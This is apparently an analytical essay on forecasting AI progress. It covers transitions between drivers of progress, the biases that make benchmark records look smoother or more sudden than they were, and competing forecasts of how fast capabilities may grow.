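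The gap may come partly from the ambiguity of "Transformer-like". One Manifold trader reports asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and being told that they count as long as the experts are transformers. Rush was unsure about diffusion models built mostly from transformer blocks. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes transformer and state-space layers.

Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a clearer rule. The transformer loses only to an architecture that differs from it at least as much as it differed from recurrent networks, and a tie goes to the transformer. Traders there put its chance of keeping the lead at 97%. This rule defines large architectural changes well but driver transitions poorly. One trader in the wager market sold a "no" position because they expected researchers to stop looking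 for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. By the architectural rule there has been no transition since 2017, while Morris counts two, human feedback and reasoning, both of which used transformers.

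## Why the record may look smoother than it was

Forecasters who count past transitions, or check whether trends continued through them, rely on results that some people chose to publish and others chose to plot. Several of those choices make progress look steadier than it was, and a few make it look more sudden.

### Successors below the record

The aggregate trend follows only the best score, so a new method that starts out worse than the old one doesn't affect the trend until it catches up. The scores below are invented.

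| Year | Old method | New method | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 5 | 44 |
| 3 | 48 | 15 | 48 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 52 |
| 5 | 55 | 46 | 55 |
| 6 | 57 | 59 | 59 |
| 7 | 58 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 58 | 68 | 68 |

The record rises by three to five points every year, and a straight line fits it well. But between years 2 and 6, the new method gained 54 points while the record gained 15. The old method had stopped improving by year 8.

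Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, has guessed that one technology can replace another without a visible jump because new approaches tend to be promising in theory but very bad at first. On this account, people tinker with prototypes, and the new technology becomes commercially viable once it is slightly better than the best version of the old one. Neural translation roughly fits this description, since it started out worse than the older systems in 2015 and passed them a year later.

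The record is arguably what most forecasters want to predict. Someone who needs to know how good the best system will be in three years may not care which method it uses, and for that purpose the smoothness is real. But the record alone doesn't show that a transition is coming. In year 5, a forecaster with a separate curve for each method would have seen the new method nine points behind and gaining about 15 a year, and could have predicted that it would overtake the old one. The smoothness also depends on when the new method happened to start. If it had started three years later, the record would have gained only two points between years 6 and 9.

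### Teams that aim just above the record

Researchers usually want to publish a new record, and they can stop work once they have one. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this partly explains why the ImageNet record rose so smoothly. He grants that growing compute also played a part.

Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. He thinks that removing it from later networks would make them much worse, even after retuning. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. He suspects that the researchers stopped improving their system once it beat the record.

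Suppose a new idea could cut the error from 5% to 4% with enough work. The first team publishes at 4.8%, and other teams achieve the rest of the reduction over the next two years. The record then shows several small steps instead of one large one. The total gain is the same, so this distorts jump sizes more than long-run slopes. A team with a weaker idea may instead add small improvements until its system passes the best published result.

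Luck also smooths the record. Suppose equally good systems score 80 on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 such systems will score about 81.9 on average, and the best of 100 about 82.5, so the record rises even though the systems haven't improved.

Greenblatt's evidence is thin. He relies mainly on one paper, says he wrote the post quickly, and names ResNet as an exception. ResNet's 3.6% error rate in the 2015 contest was a quarter lower than the batch normalisation result. The margins by which new records beat old ones would be a better test. If teams usually stop improving a method once it beats the record, most margins should be tiny, even for ideas that later proved important.

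He concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks may not carry over to a future with much more investment and different incentives. One commenter replied that the incentives will probably be much the same, with many people working hard for tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology before AI reaches human level. Another agreed that incentives add points to the curve, but said they do little to prevent a jump just before human-level AI.

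The first reply is convincing when many teams compete in public on the same measure. It is weaker when one team is far ahead, because that team can keep improving its system in private. AlphaGo had far more resources than any rival Go program, and its first published result was well above theirs.

### Tests that people stop using

Developers also decide which tests to keep reporting. They widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, to measure coding ability. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding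 evaluations*.

A forecaster who switched to the recommended test would have seen gains rise from one point a month to seven, even if the models were improving no faster. The same thing happened when researchers moved from GLUE to SuperGLUE. A chart that joins such tests end to end shows nearly constant progress, because each series stops soon after it flattens.

But OpenAI had good reasons to switch. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The slowdown therefore came at least partly from the test. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also recall some of the problems or their official solutions.

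The news site The Decoder suggests the change may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are. But the Center for AI Safety, an outside organisation, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it made the same change on its public dashboard.

Developers also drop tests on which scores are still rising. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, despite the rapid gains, because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that is right, sound tasks account for at most about 70 points of the 80.3% score, and at least about ten points came from broken tasks. Part of the steep rise was therefore as doubtful as the earlier slowdown.

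Companies also choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements included 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

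A test reported only once can't show a trend. If a developer omits a test on which its new model barely improved, the public record won't show that flat stretch. Baack and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because they studied one year of announcements and left out the longer technical documents. Independent evaluators reduce the problem by collecting scores that companies don't advertise.

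### Saturated or only stalled

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks to see which could still tell the best models apart. They calculated

**S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE**

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the expected random error in the difference between them. When the top five scores differ by no more than random error, R is near 0 and S is near 1. For 29 of the 60, S was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

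That count is sensitive to how the formula handles test size. To stop a few very large tests from dominating, the formula treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 2,500-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. With an effective 50 questions, SE is 6.3 points and S is 0.90, or very high saturation. With all 2,500 questions, SE is 0.9 points and S is below 0.01, or very low saturation. Using the full question counts leaves the ranking of the 60 benchmarks similar, but only 18% of them keep the same label, so the count of 29 is a rough indication.

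The paper usefully distinguishes two kinds of plateau. On a *saturated* test, the leading models score close together and near the maximum. On a *stagnated* test, they also score close together but could still do much better, and scores may spread out again when a new kind of model arrives. Researchers who abandon a stagnated test may therefore lose the series of results that would have shown the next transition most clearly.

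Object detection had such a series because the PASCAL VOC server kept scoring new systems after the contest ended. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, could therefore test their network on the 2010 images, where it scored 53.7 and the best earlier system had scored 40.4. If the server had closed with the contest, the series would have ended while scores were stalled.

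### Scores without a natural unit

The mix of easy and hard questions in a test can make the same progress look like a leap or a straight line. In this invented example, each system can solve every question up to some level of difficulty and none above it. Test A has 10 questions at each of 10 levels. Test B has 20 at each of levels 1, 2, 3 and 8, and 5 at each of levels 4 to 7.

| Year | Highest level solved | Score on test A | Score on test B |
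|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 7 | 70 | 80 |
| 5 | 8 | 80 | 100 |

Test A shows a leap in year 4, but test B shows a straight line for the same systems. Test A isn't the true scale either, because somebody chose how far apart its levels are.

A test can also make progress look more abrupt than it was. If 60 of the 300 problems in a mathematics test can be solved with one technique, a model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points at once, even if it has improved little otherwise. Arbitrary units therefore don't make progress look smooth by themselves. The bias appears when analysts choose the scale after seeing the data, because they can turn any rising series into a straight line by stretching the axis in the right places.

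Some measures do have meaningful units. METR's time horizon is in minutes of human work, and a difference in Elo ratings predicts the result of a game. These units narrow the choice of scale, but an analyst can still plot minutes on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Dates are safer, because if a rival needs two years to match a system's score, the lag is two years on any scale.

Combining many tests helps if their distortions are independent, but the distortions may be related. Test writers want questions that separate the current leading models, and as a result different tests may have too many questions at about the same level of difficulty. A jump on several very different tests at once is better evidence of a real break than a large jump on one.

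### Ideas and fields that left no curve

There are few scores to plot from the first three decades of AI research. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the field's history through interviews, archives and computational analysis. From 1955 to 1987, governments gave researchers large grants with little oversight, and rival camps had no common way to measure progress. When the projects fell short of their promises, funding shrank. The US government then pushed the field towards benchmarking, in which researchers compete to predict the right answers on a shared dataset.

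Benchmarking made progress easy to see and made it easier for the field to absorb newcomers. Koch and Peterson also find it inherently conservative, because it gives researchers little reason to explore beyond the approach that already scores best. They argue that it prepared the way for a "monoculture" of ever larger deep learning models after 2012. Most of the long data series available to forecasters began only after the field had reorganised around measurable gains, so the earlier disappointments appear in the histories but rarely in the charts.

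Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this system discards ideas whose value appears only later. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines beat neural networks on benchmarks, so most researchers favored them. The LSTM, published in 1997, attracted few citations for about a decade. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images by competing against another, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it.

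All these ideas eventually succeeded, so they show only that benchmarks can delay an idea. Nobody can observe the ideas that disappeared for good. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a fair argument for funding a variety of research, but it doesn't estimate how many good ideas vanish. Lost ideas would also make the record lower than it could have been, rather than smoother.

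Fields that never found a new driver cause a more serious bias. Suppose the old driver ran out in ten fields, a new one arrived in six, and researchers gradually left the other four. A list of driver transitions would contain only the six. Anyone who used it as a reference class would find that progress resumed every time, when it actually resumed in 60% of the fields.

Some fields had to wait for a successor, and progress visibly slowed while they did. Object detection had about three slow years. Its researchers could not simply adopt AlexNet. At a 2012 workshop they argued over whether its success would carry over to detection, and another early network scored only 30.5 on the 2007 version of the test, against 58.5 for the design by Girshick and colleagues.

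Progress in conversational speech recognition also sped up late. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of wrong words on a standard set of telephone calls had been 14% only a few years before. Deep learning cut it to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%, which is about the error rate of professional transcribers.

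Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) come closest to an unselected sample in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They gathered 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the website Papers With Code and used a clustering program to sort 1,079 curves of record results by shape.

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
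| Early growth, then a stall or ceiling | 378 | 35% |
| A stall, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Fewer than half of the curves rose steadily, so the smoothness of the best-known series is not typical. But this share doesn't measure how often progress continued after a transition. A curve can flatten because methods stopped yielding gains, the test reached its ceiling or researchers lost interest, and its shape doesn't show which. Several curves can also come from one benchmark, so they may not be independent.

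Some selection remains even here, because Ott and colleagues included only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates, so many neglected tests are missing.

### Collections that began with the jumps

Searching for famous breaks creates the opposite bias. AI Impacts began its survey of technology with about ninety suggested cases of possible sudden change. Of the 38 trends it investigated, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had a jump of over a century that clearly departed from the old trend. AI Impacts describes these frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps.

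The choice may have a large effect. The count of 12 big jumps among 50 technologies used a general Wikipedia list that wasn't written with jumps in mind. The person who made the count guessed that about four of the 12 would meet the strictest AI Impacts standard. That is 8% of the list, compared with 32% of the AI Impacts trends. Part of the difference comes from method, since the 8% is based on a guess and the 32% on measured data.

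Lists of AI transitions have the same problem on a smaller scale. People remember AlexNet and AlphaGo because they were surprising. They also tend to remember ImageNet rather than MNIST, where the switch to neural networks barely changed the trend until much later.

### A study with the benchmarks fixed in advance

A better study would choose its fields and tests before anyone knew the results, and would keep scoring every method until a date set at the start. The table pairs each source of bias with a rule that would reduce it.

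| Source of bias | How it makes progress look | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only records appear | Steadier | Plot every method, including those that lose |
| Teams stop just above the record | Steadier | Give every method equal tuning and compute |
| People drop stalled tests | Steadier | Score new systems on every test until the end date |
| Developers choose what to report | Either | Have outsiders run all systems in the same way |
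| Scores have no natural unit | Either | Fix the scale in advance and report results on others too |
| Fields without a successor disappear | Steadier | Draw the fields at random |
| Collectors start from famous jumps | More sudden | Draw the fields at random |

The researchers would also need a rule for faulty questions. When an audit finds some, they should remove them from the whole series and recalculate the old scores instead of ending the series. Leaked questions are harder to handle. One solution is to write new questions regularly and score the same systems on the old and new versions, so that the two series connect.

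The tests should be large, because Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more questions were better at keeping their ability to distinguish between models. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help, but that evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

Parts of such a study already exist. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard tests all models in one setup, and the experiments that trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text followed both methods, including the one that lost out. A quicker version could draw 200 series of past results at random from the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected. Researchers who had not seen the scores would use the papers alone to date each change in what drove progress, and others would then compare the trend before and after. If 35% of the sampled series stalled, the estimated share for the whole collection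 would be between about 28% and 42%.

A backward-looking study would still depend on which results people published at the time. A forward-looking study would avoid that, but at the recent pace of about one transition every three or four years, it would take more than a decade to cover even four transitions. Neither could include a method that nobody developed far enough to score.

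## What forecasters have concluded from the record

Forecasters disagree about whether these transitions are a reason to trust trend lines or to abandon them. This is partly because some want to predict benchmark scores in a few years, while others want to predict when AI could do most jobs.

### Extrapolating through a transition

Scott Alexander advises forecasters to assume the current trend will continue even if they expect the current method to fail, because he thinks a successor would most likely start at the level language models had reached and improve at the same rate. He also writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that leading companies won't risk a new method while language models still improve with scale. His forecast is a best guess, since his post *My AI Opinions* on the same blog lists fundamental limits of the current approach among the things that could delay human-level AI.

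Past transitions fit his account of the level better than his account of the timing. Neural translation and pretrained language models arrived while older methods were still improving, so there was no wait for a successor. In object detection and in Go after 2012, where the old method had stalled, the wait lasted about three years, not the few months he expects. Laboratories now have far more researchers and chips, so it is reasonable to expect a shorter wait, but the record can't confirm this.

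One objection to this kind of extrapolation is that progress may stall between one S-curve and the next, for an unpredictable length of time. AI research had two long slumps, roughly from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Yet the best rating on the Swedish chess list rose by about 50 points a year through most of the second slump. Chess programs kept their main source of gains during those years, which was faster computers, so their record is weak evidence about what happens when a field's main driver of progress stops.

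Trend lines can also mislead when the driver stays the same. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought that most scenarios in which AI fully automated AI research before 2028 involved a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) he changed that to a decent amount faster. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also found that automated coding had progressed faster over a few months than they expected, but they still consider METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding.

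### How much the slope has changed

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that language models would become useful tools but never reach general human ability. He expected someone to find a different approach at some unknown point, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only a slight change to the existing design. He predicted that this new approach would, by default, kill everyone within a year.

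Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that this would need a break unlike any in the history of machine learning. If little happened for eight years and a new method then made up the difference in one, progress in that year would be about eight times as fast as the old trend. Kwa estimated that when transformers replaced LSTMs, the rate of improvement in the best results changed by less than a factor of two. He thought it more likely that a somewhat different architecture would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029 and then speed up progress by 1.5 to 2 times.

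The earlier cases allow a wider test. The table compares the yearly rate before and after each transition, excluding the jump itself.

| Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error, halvings | 0.13 | 0.57 (2012 to 2017) | 4.4 |
| Go, Elo points | 230 | about 1,000 (2015 to 2017) | 4.4 |
| Finding names in text, F1 points | 0.19 | 0.75 (2018 to 2020) | 4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, points | 6 | 14 (reasoning models) | 2.3 |
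| English-German translation, BLEU | 0.85 | 1.3 (2016 to 2017) | 1.5 |
| SQuAD error, halvings | 0.65 | 0.76 (2018 to 2019) | 1.2 |
| Chess at 60 seconds a game, Elo points | 32 | 26 (2020 to 2026) | 0.8 |

None of the seven ratios is close to eight, which supports Kwa's main point. But four are above two, so his comparison with LSTMs understates how much a transition can speed up a single field. Alexander's rule of an unchanged rate would have forecast too little progress in every case except chess. The largest ratios are the least certain, because the old ImageNet rate comes from two contests and the later Go ratings come from games between closely related programs. The Epoch index has the broadest coverage, and its ratio of 2.3 is probably the best single guide for AI as a whole.

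Kwa also looked at cases outside AI. Early cars were only a little better than horses, and railways and ships were already making long journeys faster, so he guessed that cars less than doubled the rate at which travel was getting faster. Early refrigerators leaked ammonia into the ice and had to compete with ice shipped from Maine. Of the replacements Ruthenis had mentioned, Kwa thought only rockets had caused a real break.

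Ruthenis answered that he had only wanted to establish that small changes to a design could eventually produce a very different kind of system, whether or not performance rose smoothly. To judge whether takeoff would be sudden, he preferred to model the problem directly instead of comparing it with a reference class, and he did not want to pursue the argument. He is right that designs and scores can change at different speeds, but his prediction of a catastrophe within a year is about performance, so Kwa's comparison is relevant to it.

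### Forecasting without past cases

Google DeepMind researchers also doubt that anyone can forecast the largest changes. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people, to superintelligence, which would outperform large organisations. They distinguish *evolutions* of the current approach, which many researchers are already working on with the largest models, from more drastic *paradigm shifts*. Evolutions include continual learning and a much longer working memory. Paradigm shifts include a completely new architecture or training procedure, or a move to analog computing. They consider it nearly impossible to predict true paradigm shifts and their effects, and think such shifts are likely to come when the current approach reaches its limits.

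On this definition, reasoning models were an evolution, because they kept the transformer and added new training and longer thinking. The transformer was closer to a paradigm shift. That leaves perhaps two paradigm shifts since 2012, too few for a useful base rate. But forecasters can sometimes predict a trend without predicting the method behind it, as Hiroshi Yamashita did for Go.

Genewein and colleagues also extrapolate, multiplying yearly gains in hardware (1.5×), spending (2.5×) and algorithmic efficiency (3×) to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10×. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small improvements instead of a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise for language models. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of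 the gain they reconstructed, and its benefit grew with compute. Multiplying the three rates therefore treats them as more independent than the evidence supports, and a slowdown in spending could also slow the efficiency gains.

Ruthenis's forecast is one test of direct modelling. He expected reports of AI models making discoveries on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. By late 2026, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI systems had produced a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes fluid equations can blow up, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are. Ruthenis had allowed for this in part, writing that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might fail. He was more accurate about reinforcement learning, which he expected to work poorly where answers are hard to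 check. METR still finds models weaker on tasks that need judgement.

### A different kind of system

Steven Byrnes expects an upward break much larger than any in the table. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers have not found. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and people have used that same design to invent farming, science and computers.

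He guesses that training a human-level system with the new approach might take one gaming GPU. He also guesses that once the approach did anything that looked impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, which a team of 30 would finish in a year or less. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but has little confidence in that estimate.

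Byrnes concedes that past cases count against his view, because technologies with enormous profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions, but none of these involved dozens of well-funded teams competing on public tests for a decade beforehand.

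Critics mostly accept that the brain proves a better algorithm is possible, but they doubt it would arrive all at once. People would probably build a weak version first and combine it with language models, so its gains would blend into the existing trend. Evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several parts that were each useful alone. Language models also took years to develop into today's systems, even though the basic recipe would fit in a short guide.

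Go partly supports the critics. Its neural networks were first combined with the older tree search and trained on human games, and only later learned from self-play alone. By one rough reading of AlphaGo Zero's results, going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human's takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If a new method already needed the largest available cluster to reach the skilled level, and training compute kept growing 5× a year, that increase would take two to three and a half years. If it needed only one gaming GPU, a laboratory could supply 300 times as much immediately. The speed of the break therefore depends heavily on how much compute the method needs, and past transitions can't test Byrnes's estimate of that.

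### Which trend to extend

Extrapolation doesn't have to lead to short timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) points out that no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so forecasters need a substitute. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and asks when it would match the wages that AI could replace.

Wages are about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home earn about 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests that such jobs earn $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs. Spending on Nvidia's GPUs was about $100 billion in 2024, so it would have to grow 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings, to reach that amount.

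| How Nvidia's revenue grows | Time to $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| At a constant percentage rate | 7 to 8 years |
| By a constant amount, as since early 2023 | centuries |
| Erdil's median, with growth gradually slowing | about 20 years |

The middle row assumes that annualised revenue keeps rising as it had been, by about $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thinks this is far too pessimistic, but he also expects rapid growth to slow. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. He gives a chance of around 30% that remote work will be fully automated within ten years.

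The dotcom comparison is only one case, and Erdil doesn't estimate how often fast-growing industries slow down in this way. His argument that the choice of data series matters is stronger. Benchmark scores can keep climbing through every change in what drives progress while revenue follows a different course, because companies need time to put new abilities to use.

In his earlier essay, which criticised extrapolation, Erdil tried a method that ignores trends in AI performance. He assumed that finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's would take a total amount of compute between what people had already used and 10⁴⁵ operations, roughly the most that evolution could have used. If people had already used 10³⁰ operations and each power of ten is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers, giving a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm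 by then. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The calculation doesn't depend on how anyone counts past transitions, but it depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

### Smooth scores and surprising jobs

A forecaster can get the trend in scores right and still be wrong about what AI will do. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning specialist Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. They rated telemarketers and fashion models as at risk, and journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk because their work needed creativity or social intelligence.

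Erdil uses Frey and Osborne's earlier paper as an example of failed extrapolation, quoting a passage that says computers can only do what programmers can specify as rules. The passage gives only part of their view. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they recall that computers could already infer rules from data by the early 2010s, and that this prompted their estimate. They had also noted that a computer could in principle make a subtle joke if it had a large database of jokes and a way of judging its attempts. Their mistake was to underestimate how much learning from data would achieve without what they called major leaps.

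Each new driver changed the kind of task that AI could learn. Deep learning first worked best where people had labelled many examples. Pretraining opened up tasks for which the web had plenty of text, including writing and programming. Reinforcement learning then brought the largest gains where a program could check the answer. A forecaster could have used a 2013 chart of translation or image-recognition scores to predict later scores quite well, but not to predict that software engineers would be among the people most affected.

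In a reappraisal finished in 2023, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could now automate many virtual social interactions and creative work that recombines existing ideas. But they thought the ceiling for language models might not be far above the models of the time. They doubted that developers could enlarge the training data by orders of magnitude or would devote much more compute to training. Training compute kept growing about 5× a year, however, and reasoning models arrived within about a year. The forecast is hard to call wrong because it was conditional on no major breakthroughs, but that condition makes it little help to anyone planning for the next few years, who needs to allow for breakthroughs.

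### Thirty-seven other technologies

AI has had too few transitions to give a firm base rate, so some forecasters look at technology in general. Grace reported in 2020 that AI Impacts had examined 37 trends and found ten events that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. These included the first Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such an event in any year. Such events made up about 14% of all progress in the trends.

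AI Impacts deliberately biased its choice of trends towards those with large jumps. It collected suggestions through a cash bounty and questions on social media, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt changes. The researchers then looked for related measures that had usable data and seemed likely to contain a jump. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly deliveries of fizzy water to one researcher's street. They wanted to learn how easily they could find large jumps and what caused them.

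Jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Four of the ten largest events came from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile. Few people had been trying to set altitude records with guns, whereas thousands of researchers try to raise AI benchmark scores. Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes jumps rarer. If it does, that would help explain why neither of her two AI trends, chess and ImageNet, had a ten-year jump.

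Some of the events are a better analogy than the overall rate. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had only recently discovered the underlying process, which needs a minimum mass of material to work. This is the closest match to Byrnes's scenario, but the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, whereas he expects a small team to be enough.

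Whether a change counts as a leap can also depend on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, far faster than a ship, but a ship was still quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Similarly, GPT-3 scored far below the best systems on the old language tests, but it could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for.

The century and ten-year thresholds are too high for near-term AI forecasts. Ten years of growth at the rate METR has measured since 2023 would multiply Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by about 240 million, to around 150,000 years of work. The 37 trends are useful evidence that enormous breaks are rare, but they provide little evidence about jumps equal to a few years of progress, which matter more for a three-year forecast.

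### A three-year forecast

A forecaster can combine these pieces in a simple model. The amounts below are in years of progress at the current rate, so extending the current trend for three years gives 3.

A forecast can assume a 40 to 70% chance of a driver transition within three years, the range that a constant-rate calculation gives for plausible counts of past transitions. Each transition adds two to six years of progress, with all values in that range equally likely. The forecast can also include a 15% chance that the current driver runs out after one year and nothing replaces it in time, for a total of only one year of progress. The 15% is a guess, though the waits in Go and object detection suggest it shouldn't be zero. In the remaining cases, the old trend continues.

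If p is the chance of a transition and s the chance of a stall, the average is

**3 + p × 4 − s × 2**

because the average jump is four years and a stall loses two. With p = 0.55 and s = 0.15, this gives 3 + 2.2 − 0.3 = 4.9 years.

| Forecast | Average | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trend line | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.7 |
| 40% chance of a transition | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1 to 8.0 |
| 55% chance | 4.9 | 5.4 | 1 to 8.3 |
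| 70% chance | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1 to 8.4 |
| 55% chance, jumps of 0.6 to 2 years | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1 to 4.7 |

The trend line's range comes from Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the yearly growth of their capability index. It covers uncertainty about the slope but not about transitions. The other ranges are much wider, even though they run only from the 10th to the 90th percentile and so leave out more of the extreme cases. If the chance of a transition is 55%, the outcome falls within the trend line's range only 30% of the time.

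The model probably understates how well the trend line forecasts. Jumps of two to six years fit AlexNet and some estimates for translation and Go, but pretraining put SQuAD less than a year ahead of trend, and the first reasoning models put the Epoch index about 0.6 to 2 years ahead. The last row uses that smaller range, and its median is only 0.7 years above the trend line. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated across the arrival of reasoning models, the forecast was also only slightly too low.

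However, the model leaves out changes in the rate of progress. If a transition comes at a random moment in the three years and doubles the rate from then on, it adds anywhere from zero to three extra years of progress, and one and a half on average. So even a small jump can lead to large errors if the faster pace lasts.

The stall matters most to anyone who depends on steady progress, such as a company borrowing money to build data centres. Raising the chance of a stall from 15% to 30%, while keeping the chance of a transition at 55%, leaves the median at 5.4 years and lowers the average only to 4.6, but it doubles the chance of finishing two years behind the trend line.
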